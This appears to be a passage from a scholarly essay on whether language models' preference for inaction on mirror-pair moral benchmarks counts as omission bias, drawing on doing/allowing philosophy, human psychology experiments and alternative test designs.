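A score of (N,N) on the trolley pair isn't enough to support either the charge of bias or the deontological defence. If a model also refuses to divert the trolley onto an empty track, where it would harm no one, the doing/allowing distinction can't justify that refusal, whatever the model answers in the ordinary case.

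### Is there a principle behind double action?

The same inequalities show what someone would have to believe to answer "yes" both times. She intervenes in both frames when

*kA* < *D* < −*kB*,

which is possible only if *kA* and *kB* add up to less than zero. At least one weight must then be negative, so that something about intervening counts in its favour beyond the outcome it produces.

One possible explanation for double action is that doing good oneself matters more than merely letting good things happen. Woollard and colleagues cite Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, who argue that doing good, unlike doing harm, has no special moral significance. Suppose they are wrong, and rescuing someone by one's own act has extra moral value. A bystander who answers "yes" in the omission frame of the trolley pair would kill five people to rescue one, so that extra value would have to exceed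 the value of four lives. Any objection to killing would raise the threshold further. The idea could at most explain double action where the two outcomes are nearly equal in value.

A respondent can also reach (Y,Y) by imagining an option that the item leaves out. Suppose a cousin is about to tell the agent's sister a family secret. Someone who thinks the sister should hear it from the agent would answer "yes" to telling her and "yes" to stopping the cousin, intending to tell her afterwards. This plan is sensible, but it treats the omission frame as if it allowed a later conversation. It fails if stopping the cousin means that the sister never finds out.

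No principle discussed in the literature predicts double action in general. Gemini-2.0-flash's many (Y,Y) answers may be more likely to come from a tendency to say yes to whatever the question proposes than from any moral view.

### Consequentialists who can answer (N,N)

So far the comparison has been with a consequentialist who counts deaths, but consequentialism is broader than that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, philosophers now usually take the outcome of an act to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, not only the events it causes. The outcome of breaking a promise then includes the fact that somebody broke a promise, which a consequentialist may consider bad in itself.

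She can say the same about killing. Suppose she thinks a killing is worse than an accidental death by the equivalent of ten lives. If she diverts the trolley, she kills one person, an outcome she values at −11. If she leaves it, five people die by accident, which she values at −5, so she leaves it. In the omission frame, leaving the trolley alone results in one accidental death, at −1, while sending it back results in five killings, so she leaves it again. Her answers are (N,N), and both times she has brought about the outcome she ranks higher.

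She can say this without rejecting outcome invariance by arguing that the frames have different outcomes, because the one person's death is a killing in the first frame and an accident in the second. Lee and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to make the stated outcome of "yes" in each frame equal the stated outcome of "no" in the other. In the debt item, for example, both frames mention the promise kept and the strained finances. This instruction can match the consequences listed in the prompt but cannot match who brought them about, because reversing the default changes that.

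This simple ranking fails when killing one person would prevent several other killings. If a murderer has aimed the trolley at the five, diverting it replaces five killings with one, and an impartial consequentialist who hates killing should divert it. Many deontologists would still refuse. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Common sense says that he should keep his promise, other things being equal, even though two broken promises are worse than one.

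Agent-relative consequentialists, such as Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore, solve this by letting the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. A bystander has no reason to share that ranking. Similarly, the agent at the switch can rank five murders by someone else above one killing by her. She can then answer (N,N) and still do what leads to the best outcome by her own ranking.

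Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be turned into a consequentialist one. The method is to treat whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how outcomes rank. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes a similar claim by James Dreier, the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, that each plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. If the thesis is true, an evaluator could never show from a model's yes/no answers that the model was reasoning as a deontologist rather than as an agent-relative consequentialist.

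Not everyone accepts the thesis. Campbell Brown argues that a consequentialist cannot reproduce a theory that sometimes makes every available act wrong, because some act must always have an outcome that no other outranks. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that the recipe fails even for Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics, either because it leaves out features that are relevant on those theories or because the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. These objections matter for Dreier's claim about all plausible theories, but they don't affect the trolley pair, where a single coherent ranking is enough to show that a consequentialist can answer (N,N).

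A harder objection to answer is that an agent-relative ranking is deontology under another name. Some philosophers come close to agreeing, and infer that the distinction between consequentialism and deontology is unimportant. Portmore (2021) disagrees, arguing in *Consequentializing agent‐centered restrictions* that consequentialism accounts for agent-centered restrictions better than the usual view of them as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes, provided that the ranking rests on a Kantian theory of value. But the dispute over the name makes little difference to a benchmark. In the trolley case, the score presupposes that it does not matter whether the agent brought the death about. Many consequentialists believe this and some do not, so a deontologist's objection would be more accurate if it targeted that assumption rather than consequentialism.

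### Duties that ask for the same outcome twice

A deontologist can also be outcome-consistent without giving up any of her duties. The range in which she answers "no" twice runs from −*kB* to *kA*, so its width is *kA* + *kB*. Outcome invariance requires this sum to be zero, but the individual weights can be nonzero. If one is the negative of the other, the range again shrinks to a single point.

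A promise can count in favour of acting in one frame and against acting in the other. In OMIT's debt item, suppose that repaying the relative does more harm than good by 3 units, so *D* = −3, and that the duty to keep the promise has a weight of 5. In the action frame, the duty favours starting the repayment, so *kA* = −5. In the omission frame, it counts against cancelling the transfer, so *kB* = 5. The agent starts the repayment because −3 is greater than −5, and lets the scheduled transfer go through because 3 is less than 5, which gives the answers (Y,N). A consequentialist who gave the promise no weight would keep the money in both frames and answer (N,Y).

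The two disagree about whether to repay the debt, but both satisfy outcome invariance. The duty to repay favors the outcome in which the relative gets the money, whichever outcome is the default. An objection to doing harm applies to the intervention, and the agent intervenes against a different outcome in each frame. Outcome invariance excludes considerations of this second kind when they leave a net objection to intervening, but it is compatible with much of deontology.

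The evaluator therefore has to check, for each item, whether intervening would do a harm that somebody could reasonably object to on grounds other than its contribution to the outcome. She cannot settle this for the whole benchmark by choosing a moral theory.

### Two permissible options and one forced answer

The inequalities depend on the assumption that there is always one thing the agent should do, but most people think morality often leaves the agent a choice. In an example from the encyclopedia's article on consequentializing, you own two painkilling tablets and are in moderate pain. You have built up a tolerance, so you would need both. Two strangers are also in moderate pain, and one tablet each would be enough for them. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but it seems you are allowed to keep them.

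The example can be turned into a mirror pair. In the action frame, the tablets are in your cabinet and you can have a friend deliver them to the strangers. In the omission frame, the friend is about to deliver them and you can ask him not to. If keeping the tablets and giving them away are both permissible, and nothing else about the friend's errand matters, then "yes" and "no" are both permissible in each frame. Each of the four answer pairs, including (N,N), therefore consists of two permissible choices.

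The pair looks contradictory only if "no" means that intervening would be wrong. Outcome invariance is incompatible with claiming both that it would be wrong to give the tablets away and that it would be wrong to stop the friend from giving them away. But someone can choose not to intervene without making either claim. OMIT's baseline prompt includes the instruction to "give your own decision" and allows only two answers, so a model that considers both courses acceptable still has to choose one.

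Consequentialists can allow such choices too. One theory described by the encyclopedia uses two rankings of outcomes. The first considers how good they are for everyone except the agent. The second counts everybody but gives the agent's welfare ten times the usual weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Giving the tablets away ranks higher on the first and keeping them ranks higher on the second, so you may do either. Portmore (2003), in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation*, reaches a similar result with an agent-relative ranking, on which protecting one's own interests can be better all things considered even though it is morally worse.

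If both options are permissible, choosing inaction twice is not contradictory, but that does not explain why a respondent would keep choosing it. A respondent who wanted the tablets would keep them in both frames and answer (N,Y), and a generous one would answer (Y,N). A person with no preference might choose at random, but Gemma-3-12B's answers were far too lopsided for that. If it did regard the options as tied, something must have broken the ties in favour of the default. Leaving things alone is a reasonable way to choose between equally good options, since it saves effort. It becomes a problem when a respondent treats options as tied although one is clearly better for the person who lives with the result.

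### The scheduled operation

Lee and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a hypothetical example in which a model recommends surgery only if the hospital has already scheduled it. They use the example to illustrate the worry, and it is their best case for calling double inaction an error.

The example is strong because one person bears both the harm and the benefit. In the trolley case, the bystander who diverts the trolley kills somebody who gains nothing from it, and that person's claim not to be killed gives *kA* its weight. In the surgery case, nobody else has a competing claim. Surgery involves cutting into someone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the right against harm, as Quinn defends it, must lapse when the person wishes to undergo the harm. If the right held even against the patient's own wishes, it would take away the authority it exists to protect.

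If the patient wants whichever course is medically better, her right gives no reason against arranging the operation, and the advice should depend on *D*. When the operation is clearly worthwhile, the right advice is to arrange it, or to leave it on the schedule if it is already there. When it clearly isn't, the right advice is not to arrange it, and to cancel it if somebody already has. If the patient instead refuses the operation whatever its benefits, the right advice is again not to arrange it and to cancel it, because her refusal counts against it in both versions and nobody else would lose anything that could justify letting it go ahead. On either assumption, a deontologist reaches an outcome-consistent pair by respecting the patient's authority.

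A defender of the model's advice could say that the booking is evidence, because it suggests that a doctor has examined the patient and thinks surgery would help. *D* would then be higher in the omission frame than in the action frame, and different advice would be correct. This defense works if the prompt leaves the medical facts vague, but it fails if the prompt states them fully or explains that the booking was a clerical mistake. Suppose two patients have the same condition and the same wishes, but one is on the list only because a clerk typed the wrong name. A model that tells her to go ahead with the operation and tells the other patient not to have it has given at least one of them bad advice, unless the operation makes almost no difference either way.

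Another possible defence is that changing plans takes trouble, since arranging an operation takes time and cancelling one may waste an operating slot. This trouble acts like small positive values of *kA* and *kB*, and even a consequentialist who counts only welfare should answer (N,N) when the operation matters less than the trouble of changing course. That may well be true of a minor procedure of doubtful benefit. But when an operation could add years to the patient's life or leave her disabled, a telephone call and an empty slot matter far too little to justify opposite advice.

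## Human act-omission asymmetries and the dispute over calling them a bias

People also tend to favour inaction in medical choices, even when the same patient bears the risks of both acting and doing nothing. Psychologists described the pattern around 1990 and called it omission bias. Researchers who test language models have adopted the name and the assumption that the preference is a mistake. The human experiments are good evidence that the preference exists, but to call it a mistake, the psychologists also needed a moral argument, which philosophers dispute.

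### The risk people accept from a vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects that the government should tolerate if it made the vaccine compulsory. Any rate below 10 per 10,000 saves lives overall, yet 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine and another 57% gave figures between 1 and 8. Only 9% gave 9 or 10.

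In a variant, the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The number of lives saved at each level of risk was unchanged, but 68% of the students now tolerated a higher risk. A deontologist would expect this shift, because the original programme kills some children who would otherwise have lived, while the variant leaves no child worse off.

That defence is weaker when a parent decides for one child, who faces both risks. In a second experiment, 24 students gave usable answers about vaccinating their own imagined child against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000. On average, they would vaccinate only if the death rate among vaccinated children was at most 5.5 in 10,000. For a law covering all children, the average limit was 5.8. If the students had mainly been worried about sacrificing some children for others, they should have accepted more risk for a single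 child than for a population.

Another version suggests that part of the reluctance has nothing to do with causing death. In this version, the vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children still die of the flu. The average limit rose only to 7.1, even though any rate below 10 is an improvement. Removing the deaths caused by the vaccine closed 1.7 points of a 4.5-point gap, a little over a third.

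In a later experiment, 40 students stated how many children the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693. The ratio of flu deaths to vaccine deaths therefore fell from 258 to 11. Someone who considered a death they caused to be a fixed number of times worse than one they allowed would have given the same ratio both times. A few extreme answers can raise an average a lot, but these figures do not seem to reflect a considered moral weight.

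Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether either "omission" or "bias" is the right word for parents' reluctance to vaccinate. The vaccine-failure result gives some support to their doubt about "omission", since the students were also cautious about a vaccine that killed nobody.

### Matching intentions and outcomes

A harmful act usually shows more malice than a harmful omission, which would be a good reason to judge it more severely. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tried to remove this difference. In one of their stories, John is about to play Ivan Lendl in a tennis final and knows that an ingredient in the club's salad dressing will make Lendl ill. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing as Lendl orders it. In another, a woman who saw a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver and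 either lies to the police or keeps quiet.

The 57 students read the endings side by side, rated how immoral each was and explained their ratings. In the tennis case, 65% rated every omission as less bad than every corresponding act, and only one student rated an omission as worse. In the witness case, 68% rated every omission as less bad, and no student rated one as worse.

A follow-up made the intentions easier to compare. In the ending where John stays silent, he is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 33 students who said John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. That share is smaller than in the original study, but this does not prove that perceived intention explained the rest of the original effect, because the researchers also left out what happened to Lendl and changed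 how they asked for the judgment.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, again found that people rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples in a meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, and estimated the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. The effect survived most corrections for publication bias, of which there were some signs, but its size is uncertain.

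Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, object that such experiments match intentions and outcomes but not the rules the agent breaks. In the witness case, a lie breaks the rule against false testimony, while silence breaks at most a weaker duty to volunteer information. When Willemsen and Reuter made the act and the omission break equivalent rules, the difference in moral judgments disappeared. Their result is evidence against a general tendency to excuse omissions, but it does little to undermine the doing/allowing distinction, because making the two rules equally strict removes the difference that the distinction's defenders care about.

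### Judging an act worse and still choosing it

Spranca and colleagues also used a version of the trolley problem that forms a mirror pair. Sam, a mechanic, sees a train rolling towards some workmen and can switch it to another track with other workmen on it. The students ranked four endings.

| Ending | Train is heading for | What Sam does | Men at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three men | Leaves it | Three |
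| B | Three men | Switches it | Two |
| C | Two men | Leaves it | Two |
| D | Two men | Switches it | Three |

Of the 32 students who gave usable rankings, 21 placed A above D, and none did the reverse. Three men are at risk in both A and D, so these 21 students thought it worse to put three men in danger than to leave three men in danger. In a mirror-pair test, the respondent instead judges whether Sam should choose A or B when the train is heading for three men, and C or D when it is heading for two.

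Nine students ranked each switch below the omission with the same outcome (A above D, and C above B). Only two of the nine ranked A above B, placing letting the train run towards three men above switching it towards two. Two more ranked A and B equally. The other five would have given outcome-consistent answers in a mirror-pair test, because they thought that acting counted against Sam, but less than the extra man at risk did. A benchmark that counts double inaction would miss the asymmetry in these five students' judgments, because it detects an asymmetry only when it outweighs the difference between the outcomes.

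How much people dislike action depends on the circumstances. In the train case, ten students ranked B above C, praising Sam more for bringing about the better outcome than for leaving it in place, and nine did the opposite. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, likewise found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when both led to the worse outcome, but that the difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better one. An objection to doing harm fits these results better than a general dislike of acting does.

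A medical experiment is harder to explain in this way. In some versions, an infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment prevented that but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Others swapped the two percentages. On a scale from −100 to 100, the 48 students rated inaction an average of 16 points higher than treatment. They preferred doing nothing in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) when treatment was safer, but preferred treatment in only 3 of 144 (2%) when it was riskier.

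The preference for inaction remained, at 14 points, when the students imagined being the patient. Someone who treats her own infection does not violate anybody else's rights, so a right against being harmed cannot justify choosing the 20% risk over the 15% one. To explain their choice, some students said that they would be to blame if the treatment went wrong, or that nature should take its course. This case is the study's best evidence that a preference for inaction can be a mistake, although only a minority chose the higher risk.

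Inaction often keeps things as they are, so people who seem to prefer inaction might simply prefer the status quo. To separate the two preferences, Ritov and Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* used scenarios in which things change unless somebody acts, as in the omission frame of a mirror pair. People preferred inaction even when it brought about the change.

People may also choose omissions to avoid criticism. *The omission strategy* separates how people choose from how they judge others, and proposes that the judgments explain the choices. If observers condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, a person who wants to avoid condemnation has a reason to do nothing, whatever their own moral view of the case.

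### Whether people can state the principle

People have less reason to trust a judgment if they would disown it after noticing its cause. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared people's verdicts with the reasons they gave. Participants judged harm worse if it came from an action, if the agent intended it as a means, or if it involved physical contact. When asked to explain, they generally cited action and contact, but not the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it.

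People who distinguish acts from omissions usually know they are doing so, unlike someone who gives different answers without noticing that two questions describe the same case. This awareness does not show that their principle is right, and people can invent a principle after reaching a verdict for some other reason.

In the tennis experiment, 26 students judged the omission less harshly and gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. Spranca and colleagues reply that what matters is whether John had an option that would have led to a different outcome, and he did in both endings. That reply will convince a consequentialist, but a deontologist can accept that John could have prevented the illness both times and still deny that he contributed to it in the same way.

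The students may have been responding to something closer to the doing/allowing distinction than to action itself. In another experiment, 27 students judged a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission and keeps a radio message from getting through. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it that way. In the other, he is blocking the antenna with his body and stays where he is. He does nothing in either ending, but 14 students judged the second worse.

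In two other endings the soldier acts, either by turning the antenna the wrong way or by stepping away from an antenna that works only while he stands next to it. Again, 14 students made a distinction, and they judged turning the antenna to be worse. Their answers resemble verdicts that philosophers reach on other grounds. Blocking the antenna is like staying seated on someone's chest, which most people regard as doing harm, and stepping away is like withdrawing one's own aid, which McMahan and Woollard would often class as allowing harm. Spranca and colleagues explain the answers by whether the message would have been lost if the soldier had not been there. They assume that this is morally irrelevant, but that assumption is part of what the philosophers dispute.

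### Baron's standard

Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. Someone can have such a bias and still endorse their judgment after reflection. Under this definition, the researchers need to explain what people's goals are and why those goals, rather than the principles people state, should determine whether a judgment is biased.

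In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) argues against distinguishing harmful acts from harmful omissions by asking what reason anyone has to want others to follow a rule. Appealing to moral rules one already accepts would assume the answer, so he considers only goals, selfish or altruistic. If other people follow a rule against harmful acts alone, they may leave me without help that would benefit me far more than it would burden them. I would get that help if they followed a rule that treats harmful acts and omissions alike, so I have a reason to endorse that rule and, Baron argues, no reason to make the distinction.

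Baron applies the argument to a girl with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease and a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying from the vaccine. She should want other people to follow a rule that gives her the vaccine. If a doctor refuses because he does not want to be the cause of a death, he doubles her risk of dying. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument and reports that presenting it to people largely eliminated their preference for inaction.

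The argument is strong in this case because the girl receives both the benefit and the risk. Ritov and Baron extend the argument to groups. Suppose an agent must either kill five people or let ten die, all chosen at random from the same population. Each member of the population is twice as likely to die if the agent does nothing, so each would prefer the agent to act. Many deontologists could accept this too, because everyone affected has a reason to consent.

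In the trolley case, the person on the side track has no such reason, since he will live if the bystander does nothing and die if she acts. Baron could ask him to choose a rule before he knows where he will be standing, and the odds would then favour diverting the trolley. But a deontologist can ask why he should consider only his odds of survival if he also cares about having a say over what others may do to him. Baron accepts that if people wanted not to be actively killed, apart from any moral belief, a consequentialist would have to count that desire, but he doubts that such desires are common. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what people want when they set their moral views aside, and about whether those wants should settle a moral question.

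### Who begs the question?

In 1994, Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Baron's article with 27 commentaries. L. D. Katz wrote about begging the question when naturalizing norms. Two of Baron's co-authors also contributed. Ilana Ritov asked whether goals can be uniquely defined, and Mark Spranca asked which goals should count.

The charge of circularity has force because Baron starts by setting moral commitments aside. He does this to be fair to both sides, but a person's objection to being killed for the benefit of others may be such a commitment. Once these commitments are excluded, only goals and consequences remain, so it is unsurprising that the best rule is the one with the best consequences. A critic who rejects the starting point can accept every later step and still reject the conclusion.

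Baron argues that philosophers such as Kamm beg the question when they defend the act-omission distinction by appealing to intuitions about cases, since he thinks the reliability of those intuitions is exactly what is in doubt. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues, by contrast, that a consequentialist begs the question against her critic unless she has a compelling reason to subject ordinary intuitions to this much scrutiny.

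Baron's explanation of where the intuitions come from could provide that reason. He suggests that people learn a useful rule against harmful acts, which are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, and then apply it where the intentions are the same. He compares this to a pupil who learns the formula for the area of a parallelogram and uses it for other shapes. The explanation fits the patient who chooses the larger risk for herself, since a rule meant to protect other people has no purpose there. It is less persuasive in the trolley case, where the rule could protect a potential victim. Experiments can show that people apply the rule widely, but deciding where it stops being justified requires a view about its purpose.

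A related objection, from *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, is that the distinction between doing and allowing does not matter, in the right way, to the people who stand to be harmed. A person about to die may well care more about surviving than about whether someone kills him or fails to save him. Woollard's account suggests the reply that death is equally bad for the victim either way, but he can demand that others not take his body or property even if he is not entitled to use theirs.

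Lindsay and Gorayska (1996), in *Consequences of basing ethical judgments on heuristics*, raise a practical difficulty that even a consequentialist should accept. Every simple rule leads to some poor decisions, and it is rational to replace one only if the harm from those decisions outweighs the effort of building and adopting a better rule. Baron can agree, because he distinguishes the ideal standard for a decision from the best rule for people to follow in practice. Spranca and colleagues also say their results do not imply that people should learn to think differently about omissions. On this view, calling a judgment biased means that it departs from an ideal, which may not be a reason to change it.

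### Gains, losses and the baseline

Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory*, offers another explanation that would undermine the intuitions. She considers two cases from Quinn. In one, a rescuer can save either five people or one person elsewhere. In the other, he can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. Most people would save the five in the first case but not in the second.

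Horowitz appeals to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and give more weight to losses. People who regard the death on the road as a loss and the rescue of the five as a gain will hesitate to exchange one for the other. If this is why they hesitate, she argues, their intuition does not support a moral distinction between harming and not aiding.

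The vaccine results fit Horowitz's explanation quite well. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a 5 in 10,000 risk from the vaccine cancels the removal of a 10 in 10,000 risk from the flu, and the highest vaccine risk the students would accept averaged 5.5 in 10,000. Spranca and colleagues doubt that loss aversion can explain why some people preferred a 20% risk of brain damage without treatment to a 15% risk with it, since treatment brings a net gain. But a person might count the two risks separately, and doubling the 15% loss gives 30%, which is more than the 20% gain. The same arithmetic would describe someone who believes, as a matter of principle, that causing harm is twice as bad as allowing it, so the numbers alone are not evidence for Horowitz's explanation over the deontologist's.

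Kamm (1998) replies in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* that losses and gains do not line up with harming and not aiding. The five people waiting for rescue are alive, and they will lose their lives if nobody comes. Saving them counts as a gain only if the starting point is what would happen without the rescuer. Kamm uses that same baseline to separate doing from allowing, as the discussion of mirror pairs noted. If people must draw that distinction before they can sort the deaths into gains and losses, prospect theory does not explain it away.

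In *Reflective Moral Equilibrium and Psychological Theory*, van Roojen (1999) adds that a psychological explanation does not by itself discredit a judgment. People might give losses more weight because there is a moral reason to do so. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that a judgment is mistaken just because it has a psychological explanation. It does not justify the choice of the patient who takes the larger risk of brain damage for herself, unless she can say why the source of the damage should matter to her.

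### Changing the words and changing the facts

Some effects on moral judgment do come from wording alone. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, described the choices in trolley cases by either who would die or who would live. For example, throwing the switch would either kill the one person on the side track or save the five people on the main track. Both descriptions are true of the same act, but people agreed more with a choice when its description mentioned saving.

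The agent does the same thing under both descriptions, so the doing/allowing distinction cannot justify the difference. The train endings and the status-quo scenarios vary what happens if nobody acts, so they are not framing effects in this sense.

Wording effects might still weaken the case for the distinction indirectly, by showing that moral intuitions are unreliable in general. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues that wording and order affect so many moral intuitions that nobody is justified in trusting one without independent support. In *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) replies that a statistically significant effect can leave most intuitions unchanged. She argues that reliability depends on how likely the framing is to determine a person's verdict, and finds that the published experiments do not show this to be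 likely enough to make moral intuitions unreliable.

Demaree-Cotton's reply is more convincing for small effects than for the disease problem described earlier, in which 72% of one group and 22% of another chose the certain result. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently after reading the other version. If the figures had been 55% and 45%, the minimum would have been one in ten. But even a large wording effect would be a reason to distrust intuitions on both sides, including the intuition that five deaths are worse than one killing.

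### Using people as a baseline for models

Evaluators can compare a model's answers with people's, but there is no single human rate of omission bias. In the tennis case, 65% of the students favoured the omission, and about 30% did so after the researchers changed the story and the question. In the medical experiment, students preferred doing nothing to a safer treatment in 13% of comparisons. The tennis figures measure moral judgments about somebody else, while the medical figure measures preferences between options. A comparison is informative only if people and models answer the same questions in the same format, as they did in Cheung and colleagues' experiments.

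Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people favoured action over inaction when the decision maker held a position of responsibility. Many OMIT items make the agent a doctor, a manager or an official, so a human baseline taken from stories about private individuals could be misleading for those items.

The experiments are perhaps more useful as tests of why a respondent prefers inaction. An evaluator could present a model with the case where the vaccine kills only children who would have died anyway. If the model became willing to vaccinate, its earlier reluctance probably had something to do with harming children who would otherwise have lived. The evaluator could then present the case where the vaccine sometimes fails but has no side effects. If the model still refused to vaccinate, even though the vaccine lowered the death rate, its reason could not be an objection to doing harm.

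None of this settles which answers a researcher should mark as wrong, since people and models may share a mistake or a defensible principle. Baron makes a similar point about his own field. People who still judge two cases differently after seeing them side by side usually endorse a rule that fits their answers, so a researcher cannot show that they broke their own rules. He concludes that she has to state her moral standard openly instead of just calling the answers inconsistent. For a mirror pair, that standard is outcome invariance.

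## Test designs that vary the distinction or hold it fixed

An evaluator can study acts and omissions without adopting outcome invariance. She can vary whether the agent acts, measure how much the verdict changes, and report the effect without scoring any answer as wrong. She can also keep the moral facts fixed and look for verdict changes that no moral theory would justify, or tell the model which norms to follow and check whether it does. Researchers mostly built these designs for other purposes, but they help explain why a model answers (N,N).

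### Rating the same harm as an act and as an omission

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses causal diagrams to build OffTheRails, an early benchmark of this kind. The items vary whether the harm is a means to some good or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. These three choices give eight conditions, and GPT-4 filled in the templates for 50 scenarios, for a total of 400 items.

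In one scenario, an architect named Noor renovates a park, and the residents lose a place they love during the work. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor does not prevent it. Respondents rate how permissible Noor's conduct was and whether she intended the harm. The park's fate is the same in both versions, so the design compares "yes" in the action frame of a mirror pair with "no" in the omission frame. Respondents who rate the two differently are distinguishing acts from omissions, whether or not they think the renovation is worthwhile.

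The design also separates whether Noor brings about the harm from whether the harm is part of the default trajectory, two facts that a mirror pair changes together. In some conditions Noor renovates the park herself, but a city mandate would have closed it anyway.

The researchers tested 100 people on ten of the scenarios and expected them to judge acts less permissible than omissions. They report no credible effect, but their table of estimates shows that people judged acts slightly more permissible. The difference was 0.08, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.02 to 0.15, which excludes zero. By "no credible effect" they may mean none in the predicted direction. Whether the harm would have happened anyway mattered more, with a difference of 0.24. GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed no clear difference between acts and omissions.

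We can infer little about killing from these results, because Fränken and colleagues used only mild harms and benefits in this experiment. They had found earlier that severe harm can hide other effects. But losing a park for a few months needs little justification, and a better park may justify it whether Noor acts or stands by. The omission version also introduces a second person, whose plans Noor would have to obstruct. The researchers suggest this is one reason their effects were weak.

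*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took existing stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled each story with the factors that the original experimenters had studied, including action and omission. It then estimated how much weight people and models gave to each factor. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but still weighted the factors quite differently. A high rate of agreement with people is therefore not evidence that a model treats omissions as people do.

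### The inaction coefficient in Moral Machine studies

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on Moral Machine dilemmas, the self-driving-car cases that Oh and Demberg also used. Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 cases. The researchers estimate how much each of the nine features that vary between cases affects the model's choices on average. The coefficient for intervention is the chance that the model spares a group when this means staying on course, minus the chance when it means swerving. A positive value is a preference for inaction.

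The coefficient has a simple relation to the answer pairs of a mirror-pair test. Suppose that for every case there is another with the two groups swapped. The model stays on course twice if it answers (N,N), once if it is outcome-consistent, and never if it answers (Y,Y). It therefore stays on course in a share of cases equal to ½[1 + P(N,N) − P(Y,Y)]. Subtracting the share in which it swerves gives

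intervention coefficient = P(N,N) − P(Y,Y).

A coefficient near zero can therefore hide many changed verdicts, because it shows which way a model leans but not how often the default changes its verdict. On OMIT, Grok 4.3 answered (N,N) in 11.9% of pairs and (Y,Y) in 14.7%. Its answers favoured different outcomes in more than a quarter of pairs, yet its coefficient would be about −0.03.

The coefficient also doesn't show why a model leans towards inaction. Because the car hits somebody in every case, a model that avoids killing and a model that avoids any intervention would both tend to stay on course. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to add cases in which swerving harms no one.

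bin Ahmad and Takemoto do not score a preference for inaction as an error, but they do compare models with people. They take the difference between the model's coefficient and the human one for each feature, square the nine differences, add them up and take the square root. A difference of 0.3 on intervention then adds as much to the distance as a difference of 0.3 on sparing humans over pets. Anyone who reads a short distance as a sign of good judgment is taking the human preference on each feature as the standard.

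### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

In *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Bertram Gawronski and colleagues try to measure three influences on moral choices separately. In their CNI model, a respondent follows the consequences with probability *C*. If she does not, she follows the relevant moral norm with probability *N*. If she follows neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

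To estimate these probabilities, the researchers vary both what the norm requires and which choice has better consequences. Suppose a doctor can give patients a drug that will kill a few of them. In some versions the drug saves many more lives, and in others it only prevents a mild illness. The doctor decides either whether to give the drug or whether to stop a colleague from giving it. The table shows the probability of acting in each case, and its value when *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6.

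| Possible action | Norm | Better consequences | Probability of acting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the life-saving drug | Forbids acting | From acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.44 |
| Give the drug for mild illness | Forbids acting | From not acting | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.14 |
| Stop the drug for mild illness | Requires acting | From acting | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.79 |
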